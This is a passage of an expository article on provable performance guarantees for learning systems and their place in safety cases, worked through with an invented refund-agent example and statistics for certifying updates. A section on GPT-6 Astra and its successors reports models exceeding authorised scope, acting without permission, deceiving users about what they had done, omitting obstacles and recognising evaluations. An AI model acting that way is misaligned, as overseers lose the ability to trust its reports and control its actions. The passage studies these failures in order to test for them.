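# Provable performance guarantees for learning systems and their use in safety cases

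## Background: safety cases, learning systems and guarantees

A provable performance guarantee for a learning system is a mathematical statement about how well the system performs, which holds under listed assumptions. It usually applies when engineers retrain or edit the system. The guarantee is that, with a stated probability, the new version performs no worse than the old one, or that its error rate stays under a limit.

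Such guarantees matter most when someone must decide whether to put a system into service. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, the developer prepares a safety case for that decision, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A performance guarantee can support part of that argument. How much it supports depends on what the proof covers and whether its assumptions are true of the system.

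### What a safety case contains

Safety cases originated in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where developers had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that AI developers have begun to take an interest in safety cases, and divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. They concern outcomes, so testing with the best available methods does not qualify as an objective. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The evidence includes test results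 and expert reviews. The argument explains how the evidence shows that the objectives are met, and it has to convince reviewers, who presume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

In an invented example, an online shop uses a software agent to decide refund requests. The agent handles 1,000 requests a day and decides 90% of them correctly, so on an average day it makes about 100 mistakes, granting some refunds the shop did not owe and refusing some that it did. Payment software outside the agent blocks any refund above 200 euros, so a wrong refund can cost the shop at most 200 euros. The agent could make a far more severe mistake by disclosing another customer's data, such as an address or order history, when it answers a customer, and the shop could not undo the disclosure. The shop's engineers update the agent regularly.

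A safety case for the money side of this fits in three lines:

- Claim: at 1,000 requests a day, wrong payments cost the shop no more than 30,000 euros on an average day.
- Argument: no payment can exceed 200 euros, and the agent decides at most 15% of requests wrongly, so the average daily loss is at most 150 times 200 euros.
- Evidence: a test of the payment block, and a staff review of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, of which 900 were right.

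The middle line extends the result from one sample to all the requests that the agent will meet. The staff found 10% wrong in the sample, and the margin of five percentage points between 10% and 15% is meant to allow for chance variation in sampling. Statistical analysis is needed to determine whether that margin is large enough. The three lines don't address the disclosure of customer data, which would need a separate claim.

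Larger cases repeat the same pattern many times. Engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also uses. A claim appears as a goal. A strategy breaks the goal into smaller goals, and this continues until each of the smallest goals has a "solution", a piece of evidence that meets it. Assumptions and context appear beside the goals that depend on them, so a reviewer can see what to challenge.

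Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence for the effect of safety cases on safety. Even so, most practitioners consider them effective.

### Why a learning system fits badly

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification, and reviewers can check the finished program against each requirement. A learning system has no complete specification. Developers collect representative examples and the system learns its behaviour from them, so data sets replace the detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues describe it. Their worked example is a road-sign detector. An engineer can require that it never miss a stop sign, but nobody can list every image that might contain one, and a single high-definition video frame holds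 more than six million numbers.

The refund agent has a milder form of the same problem. The shop's written rules cover ordinary refund requests, but not one from a customer whose parcel went missing for six weeks and then arrived broken. "90% correct" can therefore only mean that an experienced member of staff would have made the same decision on 90% of requests.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude from the missing specification that a learning system cannot credibly be considered free of faults. Assessors of conventional critical software can sometimes entertain that idea, but machine-learning failures are too easy to find for anyone to believe it. If that is right, and experience with deployed models gives little reason to doubt it, a safety case for a learning system has to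 argue about how often the system fails and how much harm each failure can cause.

The second difficulty is that the systems being assured keep changing. Bensalem and colleagues list continuous revision among the factors that make these systems hard to engineer safely. A safety case describes a system at one moment, and every later update weakens the case. Buhl and colleagues address this by including a buffer in their sketch of a case for a frontier AI system. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the system has used up this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

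When an agent is updated often, the 1,000 decisions that the shop's staff reviewed soon describe a version that no longer runs. The shop can repeat the review at each update, which takes a lot of work, or it can base the safety case on the procedure that approves updates. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) explain in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that if the initial version is safe, and no new version performs worse than the one before it, then all the later versions are safe too. They acknowledge that this assumes the performance score captures every danger. The refund agent's current score does not, because an update could raise the share of correct decisions to 92% and also make the agent more careless with other people's addresses.

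### Policies, performance and error

In this literature, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. The rule is usually probabilistic. For example, the refund agent might grant a borderline request with probability 0.7 and refuse it with probability 0.3.

Expected performance is the average score that a policy earns over the situations it will meet, each weighted by how often it occurs. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the agent's expected performance is 0.90. For tasks that run over many steps, Papini and colleagues define expected performance as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ₊₁], where π is the policy, rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

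The shop can only estimate expected performance from a finite number of requests, so an update that scores better may actually be worse. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, call the version now in use the incumbent, the proposed new version the candidate, and the rule that chooses between them the gate. The simplest gate accepts any candidate that scores higher on a test. Suppose the incumbent decides 90% of requests correctly and a candidate only 89%. On a test of 500 random requests, the candidate will still score above 90% about one time in five.

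The error probability is the stated chance that the certifying procedure approves something it should have refused. With an error probability of 5%, the procedure passes an unacceptable candidate at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the agent has a 5% chance of misjudging a request, or that a particular approved candidate has a 5% chance of being bad.

### Three kinds of guarantee

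Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, can provide guarantees that cover every possible input. The shop's payment block is easy to verify because it is a few lines of ordinary code that stop any payment above 200, so a short proof covers every amount. The agent itself is harder to verify. According to Bensalem and colleagues, methods that check whether a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes slightly can handle either a limited number of neurons or changes to a limited number of input values. Verification was already difficult for conventional programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Even with unlimited computing power, proving that the refund agent decides every request correctly would require a definition of "correctly" for every request.

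Statistical bounds ask for less. They concern a rate over the cases that arise in use, and they follow from a finite sample. Bensalem and colleagues define the relevant quantity as the sum, over all inputs, of the probability that the input occurs, counted only where the system gets it wrong. A rare kind of request therefore adds little to the total, however badly the system handles it. To bound the rate from data one can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities. If a share p̂ of n independently drawn decisions is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

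p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For the shop's review, p̂ is 0.90 and n is 1,000. With δ at 5%, the amount subtracted is 0.039, so the agent is right on at least 86.1% of requests and wrong on at most 13.9%, which is within the 15% limit in the three-line safety case. If the staff had reviewed only 100 decisions and found 90 correct, the bound would have been 77.8% and the argument would have failed, even with the same 90% on the evidence line. The calculation assumes that the reviewed decisions are a random sample of those the agent will face, that the staff judged them correctly, and that the agent has not changed since.

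An asymptotic result describes where training tends if it continues forever, but for a system that learns while it serves customers, performance during training matters more. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in small steps in the direction that seems to improve its performance. Under mild conditions, they converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve. Papini and colleagues cite this result but also point out that performance under most learning algorithms fluctuates during training.

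The wait can also be impractically long. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) describe an agent in a corridor where two of the three available actions lead away from the goal. If the corridor has 50 positions and the agent acts at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and until then the method has nothing to learn from. At a million steps a second, that takes decades. Kakade and Langford asked which measure of performance is sure to improve at each update and what level a learner reaches in reasonable time, deliberately leaving out the quality of the eventual policy. A safety case needs answers to questions like the two they asked. Asymptotic results can be a good reason to choose one training method over another, but they provide no performance figure for the version that is deployed.

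### Where the idea comes from

Three works set the pattern for later guarantees. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved that a cautious learner, which at each update mixes a little of a new policy into the old one, improves with every update with probability at least 1 − δ. They acknowledge that the improving measure averages over starting situations that the experimenter picks, and that an update is not in general guaranteed to improve performance from the system's actual starting situations. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite brings more expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine must therefore pass over every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, a limit Schmidhuber traced to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system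 containing arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave a method that a company could use. The user sets a performance floor and an error probability, and the algorithm proposes a candidate policy from one part of the recorded data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

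Later work has amended all three. Thomas and colleagues tried the 2002 method on a small grid puzzle and found that it needed more data than their plots could show before it made a single change. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that no version of the method kept its per-step guarantee under function approximation, the use of a fitted model in place of an exact table of values, which any large system requires. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the demand for a mathematical proof of benefit impractical and replaces it with testing, so the result again depends partly on chance. Thomas and colleagues wrongly put the chance of at least one bad approval over k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At an error probability (δ) of 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after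 twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

Current work starts from that problem. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program but accept a statistical certificate in place of the proof. They divide the allowed error probability across the whole series of updates, so that the chance of ever accepting one that brings no improvement stays under a single limit. Gao and colleagues consider this too strict because it rejects good updates, and instead limit the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted. In their experiments, with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the updates accepted by a gate that passes any higher score were no better than what they replaced. Their gate reduced this to 2.78%.

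## Reading the claim: what a performance guarantee says and leaves out

"With 95% confidence, the new version is no worse than the old one" is too short to check. A reviewer can't tell from it which errors the engineers counted, on which requests, or how long the result stays good. For an update to the refund agent, the full statement might run like this:

> On requests like those the shop received in May, version 8's average accuracy is at most one percentage point lower than version 7's. Experienced staff judge which decisions are correct. The test used has at most a 5% chance of approving a version whose accuracy is more than one percentage point below version 7's. The result applies only to version 8 as it stood on 1 June, and the shop will rely on it until 31 August.

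| Part of the claim | In the refund agent's guarantee | Risk if the claim leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of requests decided correctly | Readers assume that it covers data disclosures too |
| Comparator | Version 7 | The engineers compare with a weaker, older version |
| Margin | One percentage point | "No worse" hides a large permitted loss |
| Error probability | At most 5%, for one test of one candidate | Readers apply the 5% to a whole year of updates |
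| Population of cases | Requests like those of May | The test contains mostly easy requests |
| Period | June to August | The shop still relies on the result at Christmas |
| Object certified | Version 8, frozen | The engineers retrain it and keep the certificate |

### Details that change the meaning

A small change in how engineers compute the measured quantity can reverse the result. Suppose the shop measures money, and compared with version 7 a candidate saves 5 euros on 97 requests out of 100 but loses 200 euros on each of the other three, a net loss of 115 euros. Engineers often cap extreme values because most statistical bounds get tighter as the range of scores shrinks. With a cap of 20 euros in either direction, the same candidate appears to gain 425 euros. Wu and colleagues warn that a certificate for a capped score proves an improvement only in the capped score, and that the raw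 quantity may still have fallen.

The error probability is a property of the test, taken over all the samples of requests that the shop might have drawn. What counts as an error depends on the claim. Wu and colleagues certify strict improvement, so in their scheme it is an error to approve a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. Under the shop's one-point margin, that approval would be correct, and so would approving a version half a point worse. Two procedures can therefore both have a 5% error probability and still differ in which versions they should refuse. A low error probability is also easy to get, since a gate that refuses every candidate never approves a bad one, so it also matters how often the procedure approves a candidate that is better.

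Software engineers describe the population of cases by an operational profile, the probability of each input in actual use. The weighted error rate that Bensalem and colleagues use is the same as the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. If the profile changes, so does the error rate. For example, if the agent gets 95% of ordinary requests right but only 45% of those about missing parcels, and 100 of the day's 1,000 requests are about missing parcels, it decides 900 correctly, or 90%. If a postal strike raises the missing-parcel requests to 200 of the 1,000, the share falls to 85%, even though the agent has not changed.

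Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise the common practice of fitting a single failure probability to all field data, because it can hide situations in which a component is weak. Their example is a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain. They split the operating conditions into situations and keep a separate estimate for each, plus an overall figure weighted by how often each situation occurs. The overall figure is a marginal guarantee, so it does not guarantee performance in any one situation. Separate estimates are more informative but require more data, because each situation needs its own and three yes-or-no conditions already make eight situations.

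The population that a guarantee covers can also be a stored test set. In a short demonstration, Wu and colleagues tested updates to an image classifier on pictures drawn at random from a fixed pool, and they claim an improvement only on that pool. If the shop replays the same 5,000 stored requests at every update, its proof covers those requests, and extending it to next month's customers takes a further argument.

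The expected number of events depends on the period as well as the rate. The shop handles 365,000 requests a year, so at a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 it should expect about 36 disclosures a year. For a 90% chance of getting through a year without one, it would need a rate of about 1 in 3.5 million. For systems that learn in use, researchers often bound a total loss over the period, called regret, instead of a rate.

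### A frozen model or a training procedure

Engineers use "the system" to mean either a model they have finished training or the process that keeps producing new models, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the other.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an automated training loop that proposes a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. The loop trains a copy of the current model with the new setting, and the copy scores better. To justify installing that copy, the developer freezes it and compares it with the current model on newly drawn examples, each of which counts as one observation. Using the lower learning rate in all future training requires evidence about its average effect. Because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, the developer has to run the old and new procedures several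 times from fresh random starts, and each pair of complete runs counts as one observation. Scoring one trained model on 10,000 requests measures that model precisely but is still only a single observation of the procedure.

A certificate for a procedure covers the average over training runs, so a single run can still produce a bad model. Suppose the shop trains the agent 20 times with a new recipe. Nineteen of the resulting models decide 92% of requests correctly and one decides 70%. The average is 90.9%, better than the incumbent's 90%, so the recipe might qualify for a certificate. But if the shop installed each new model without testing it, roughly one retraining in twenty would give customers a model that decides only 70% of requests correctly. The shop would still have to test each model before installing it, and the certificate would then mainly help it decide how to spend its training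 budget.

For an agent that engineers update often, I would expect most safety cases to need certificates for frozen versions.

Such a certificate lapses as soon as anyone changes the version. Wu and colleagues likewise require the developer to re-examine the premises of their guarantee if the score, the population of cases or the system changes in a way the certificate did not cover. Rewriting the refund agent's instructions or connecting it to a new order database would be enough to require this, even if the underlying model stays the same.

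### Relative and absolute safety

A non-degradation guarantee compares a new version with the incumbent, so its value depends on how good the incumbent is. If version 7 discloses data on 1 request in 10,000, then a version 8 that provably discloses no more often may still do so 36 times a year. The shop could therefore have an unacceptable product even though the proof is sound.

To make an absolute claim about an updated version, the shop has to start from an absolute claim about an earlier one. The staff review in the three-line safety case showed that the agent was right on at least 86.1% of requests, with an error probability of 5%. If version 8 passes a test with a margin of one point, also at 5%, then it is right on at least 85.1%, and the chance that either step went wrong is at most 10%. Wrong decisions stay at or below 14.9%, just inside the limit of 15%. Version 9 could pass the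 same test against version 8 and be right on only 84.1%, so the safety case would fail even though every update had passed.

Developers of large AI models often publish relative claims. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from live use and from people who deliberately try to provoke unsafe answers. How reassuring this is depends on how safe GPT-5.6 Sol was. OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, so a later model could improve on GPT-5.6 in that respect and still be worse than GPT-5.5. Comparing each candidate with both the incumbent and a fixed older version would reveal this.

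### Averages and severe errors

Suppose an update raises the refund agent from 90% to 92% correct, while disclosures of customer data rise from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 1,000. The agent now makes 80 wrong decisions a day instead of 100, but it discloses a customer's data once a day instead of once every ten days. A working test of expected performance would approve this update, because expected performance rose. Even if the staff marked every disclosure as a wrong decision, the extra disclosures would lower the score by only about 0.1 percentage points.

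One remedy is to weight each error by the harm it does. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk in this way, as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it causes and p(ω) is its probability. By this measure the update avoids 20 wrong decisions a day, worth at most 200 euros each, so it saves up to 4,000 euros. It adds 0.9 disclosures a day. The update therefore reduces expected harm only if a disclosure costs less than about 4,400 euros, and someone at the shop has to decide whether it does.

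Weighting also increases the number of requests the shop needs to observe. The amount that Hoeffding's inequality subtracts is proportional to the range of the scores. If a disclosure counts as much as 100 wrong decisions, the range becomes about 100 times as wide, and the shop needs about 10,000 times as many requests for the same precision. Bounds that account for how much the scores actually vary require fewer, but the shop still has to observe enough requests to estimate how often the rare event happens.

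A separate claim with its own limit, such as "the agent discloses data on fewer than 1 request in 10,000", is easier to review. Nobody then has to assign a value to a customer's address, and more correct refunds cannot offset more disclosures. The shop does need evidence that the agent stays within the limit.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

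The staff review of 1,000 decisions is therefore very weak evidence about disclosures. Had the staff looked for disclosures and found none, the upper bound on the disclosure rate would be 3 in 1,000, or three a day. An agent that disclosed data on 1 request in 1,000 would still get through such a review with no disclosures 37% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean trials, which is a month of its traffic. Hoeffding's inequality, which worked well for the 90% figure, would require about 150 million clean trials for the same claim because it doesn't account for how rare failures are.

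A candidate's true disclosure rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 requests without a disclosure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one disclosure needs about 47,000 trials, and the shop must choose it in advance. Switching to it after a disclosure in the original test would raise the error probability from 5% to about 7.6%. Wu and colleagues note that, in general, enlarging the sample after an unsuccessful test does not make the result valid.

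All of this assumes that someone notices every disclosure. If the shop searches the agent's replies with software that catches 80% of disclosures, it needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a reported failure rate of zero. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. With 100 trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and with 10,000 trials, of up to 0.03%. Either way, the improvement over 48% is large. But the bound applies only to situations like those in the evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledges in a change log entry to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Eastern Eye's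 *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated scenarios, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and found that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of how little testing can prove about very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for some time without failure should give it about even odds of running that long again. After 30,000 clean requests, the shop therefore has roughly a 50% chance of another 30,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider life-critical software such as flight controls, where a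 typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also reject the popular alternative of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

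The shop's target is far less demanding, so a month of testing can be enough. But if the engineers replace the agent every week, each version handles only 7,000 live requests, and even a record with no failures supports a bound no better than about 1 in 2,300. The shop must either update less often or test each version on many more requests before release. If it also wants to show that a candidate discloses data no more often than the incumbent, it may need an even larger sample.

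### What prior knowledge can save

The shop usually knows something about an agent before testing it, and can use that knowledge through Bayesian statistics. Before the test, the assessor states how plausible each possible failure rate is. These judgements form the prior, which the assessor then updates with the test results. But few assessors can defend a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience can produce more confidence than the evidence justifies. Littlewood, Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this problem. The assessor commits only to one or two statements they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with the statements.

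Let b be the limit that the shop wants to establish, here 1 in 10,000. Suppose the assessor will say only that, with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than some smaller value ε. In the least favourable prior, the favourable share θ sits exactly at ε, and everything else sits just above b, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

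θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

If the assessor is 90% confident at the start that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, about 8,300 clean trials raise the confidence in the 1 in 10,000 limit to 95%, far fewer than the 30,000 needed without prior knowledge. If the initial confidence is 50%, about 33,000 trials are needed, so the prior knowledge saves nothing. If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 but will not commit to a lower limit, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many clean trials follow, because no amount of testing can distinguish a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 from one that is higher by an arbitrarily small amount.

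So prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only when the assessor has good grounds for believing something stronger than the claim. The strongest such belief is that the program contains no faults, and 90% confidence in that would cut the number of clean trials needed to about 7,500. Bensalem and colleagues rule this belief out for learning systems, but the shop could defend it for ordinary access-control code that prevents the agent from reaching other customers' records. The shop would then be relying on knowledge about the code, and the agent's behaviour would matter much less.

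Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao conclude in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020) that it is optimistic to use the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new system, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable.

A calculation with the refund agent shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop thinks the old version is equally likely to disclose data on 1 request in 1,000 or on 1 in 100,000. It assumes the same two possibilities for the new version and then sees 3,000 clean requests. A version with the higher rate would rarely produce that result, so the shop concludes that there is only a 5% chance that the new version has the higher rate. But suppose the update actually reduced the higher rate to 1 in 3,000 and left the lower rate unchanged. A version with a rate of 1 in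 3,000 would handle 3,000 requests without a disclosure fairly often, so the improvement makes a bad version harder to detect. The correct chance that the new version exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 is then 27%.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the release at the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on traits such as "model laziness", according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. But the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also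 went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

A gate that measured only how much work the model completed might well have passed the model, since a less lazy model completes more. OpenAI caught the regressions because it tested these behaviours separately. The company still hopes to use the same base model for further training, according to the Wall Street Journal report that the commentator Zvi quotes. Its decision applied to one frozen model, and the training that produced that model can continue in a changed form.

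According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company identifies a way in which a model misbehaves, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test for it and compares the results across generations of models. Separate tests cover getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, and taking destructive or unauthorised actions, among other behaviours. This protects against known problems, but OpenAI concedes that it cannot test a model in every situation. There is also no dedicated test for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

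Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Both successors therefore did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some aspect of honest reporting, yet OpenAI withheld only GPT-6.1. The regression in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller, and GPT-6.1 also had its problem with scope. If OpenAI published a margin for each behaviour before testing, outsiders could check whether a release had met it.

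Zvi is less reassured by the similar scores. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so a model that scores the same as its predecessor may be worse. The card partly supports this, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results and its behaviour with customers come from different populations of cases.

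## Testing one change against the current system

Once the shop has written down what it wants to claim about version 8, it needs evidence comparing version 8 with version 7. The most direct evidence comes from running both versions on the same new requests. If the shop can't do that, it can estimate version 8's performance from version 7's records, or it can use a training method that departs from version 7 only where those records are plentiful. Each approach comes with a proof, but the data required ranges from about 1,500 requests to several decades of the shop's traffic.

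### A paired test on fresh requests

In a paired test, both versions decide the same randomly drawn requests. Version 7 continues to serve the customers, and version 8 only records what it would have decided. Let r be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The difference in score on request i is

Xᵢ = r(candidate, i) − r(incumbent, i).

For each request, the score difference is 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The true gain, μ, is the average of this difference over all the requests the agent will receive.

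The engineers must freeze the candidate before they draw the requests, and they must fix the number of requests, n, in advance. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the gain that is correct with probability at least 1 − α:

L = X̄ − √( 2 ln(1/α) / n ),

where X̄ is the average difference in the sample. The gate accepts the candidate if L is above zero.

A candidate that really is better can still fail this test through bad luck. If the shop is willing to accept a chance β of that happening, a sufficient sample size, as Wu and colleagues show, is

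n > (2/μ²) ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β) )².

The lower bound subtracts √(2 ln(1/α)/n) from the observed average. With probability at least 1 − β, the observed average falls short of μ by no more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n). The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if μ is larger than the sum of these two amounts, and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose version 8 is two percentage points better, and the shop sets α at 0.05 and β at 0.2. The two square roots are 1.73 and 1.27, so the squared sum is about 9. Multiplying by 2/0.02², which is 5,000, gives about 45,000 pairs, or a month and a half of traffic. For a gain of one point, the shop would need 180,000 pairs.

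A sign test needs far fewer requests. It counts only the requests that exactly one of the two versions gets right. If the versions were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right, as in a fair coin toss. If the candidate is right on W of M such requests, the p-value is the probability that M fair coin tosses produce at least W heads. The gate accepts the candidate if the p-value is at most α.

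Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of requests and the candidate is right in six out of ten disagreements. The gain is again two points (6% minus 4%). In a sample with 150 disagreements, the candidate has to be right in at least 86 to pass. For an 80% chance of passing, the shop needs a little over 150 disagreements, or about 1,500 requests instead of 45,000.

Most of the saving comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which the versions disagree on every request. If they disagree on only 10%, the variance of X is a tenth as large, and so is the required sample. The remaining factor of about three comes from using exact binomial probabilities in place of a general inequality. A gain of two points can need quite different samples depending on how often the versions disagree:

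| Share of requests with a disagreement | Disagreements won by candidate and incumbent | Pairs needed for a sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 to 1 | About 600 |
| 10% | 6 to 4 | About 1,500 |
| 18% | 10 to 8 | About 2,800 |

The last row is the extreme case for versions that are right on 90% and 92% of requests, because the two versions never make the same mistake. Small edits tend to leave most decisions unchanged, so they need the least testing.

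Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, use a standard identity to explain why pairing helps. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two versions' variances minus twice their covariance. Two versions of one agent usually find the same requests hard, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. If the shop instead tested each version on its own random sample, it would need about 2,500 requests per version, and staff would have to judge all 5,000 decisions. In the paired test, staff can skip every request on which the versions made the same choice, which leaves about 150 to judge. This doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions share, so the shop still needs a separate review to support any claim about absolute accuracy.

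An agent that acts with some randomness can get different results on the same task from one run to the next, which adds noise to the comparison. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the developer reduces this noise by giving both versions the same random seed on each task, and a separate working copy of the environment so that neither affects the other. *SAGE* (2026) applies the exact binomial test to agents that edit their own skills. The agent keeps an edit only if the candidate wins a large enough share of the tasks where the two versions disagree and stays under a cap on regressions, so an edit that fixes many tasks can still be rejected for breaking too many others.

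### Testing with a margin

The shop's claim about version 8 permits a loss of up to one percentage point. Supporting this claim requires a non-inferiority test, in which the lower confidence limit on the difference must be above −1 point. This test is easily confused with a much weaker rule, under which the shop releases version 8 unless the data show a loss of more than one point. That rule only requires the *upper* confidence limit to be above −1 point, and noisy data make it easier to pass.

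Suppose version 8 is in fact three points worse, and the versions disagree on 10% of requests. Under the weaker rule, the engineers would release version 8 about 77% of the time if they tested it on 200 requests. With 50 requests, they would release it about 88% of the time, so they could improve their chances of a release by testing less. Under the non-inferiority test with 200 requests, they would release it about 0.5% of the time.

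Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with 32 groups of cases and 512 examples in each. In one group, the candidate did worse than the current system by slightly more than the permitted amount. The rule based on detecting harm released it in 99.7% of trials, a rule that compared the plain averages released it in 41%, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%, within its 5% limit. Releasing it would have done little damage, because the excess loss was only 0.002 on the score. The harm-detection rule did so badly partly because it corrected for running 32 tests, and so required stronger evidence of harm in each group to reject the candidate.

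The non-inferiority test needs no such correction. A harmful candidate can be accepted only if it passes the test in a group it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many groups there are. But a good candidate has to pass in every group, so the shop needs more data. If the margin is one point and the candidate is two points better in every group, Zhang and colleagues' formula, using Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 20,000 requests for a single group. For eight groups, it gives about 30,000 per group, or 240,000 in total. In their experiments on a public data set of digit images, the procedure kept the incumbent in every run because the samples were too small to certify anything. One of the rejected candidates had a higher average accuracy than the incumbent.

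The amount of data a test with a margin needs depends on the distance between the true difference and the permitted loss. If version 8 is two points better than version 7, that distance is three points, and a test based on the normal distribution needs about 700 pairs when the versions disagree on 10% of requests. If the versions are equally good, the distance is one point and the test needs about 6,200 pairs. The plain sign test doesn't apply here because it tests against a difference of zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that a normal approximation does not automatically give a guarantee for a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality does, but it needs 180,000 pairs when the versions are equally good. Bounds that take the observed variance into account are the sensible compromise for a shop in this position.

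### Estimating the candidate's performance from old records

Staff can judge from the file whether a refund was owed, but other outcomes depend on what the customer does after the decision. Suppose the shop scores each decision by whether the customer orders again within three months. The shop can see this for version 7's decisions, but nobody can observe how a customer would have reacted to version 8's.

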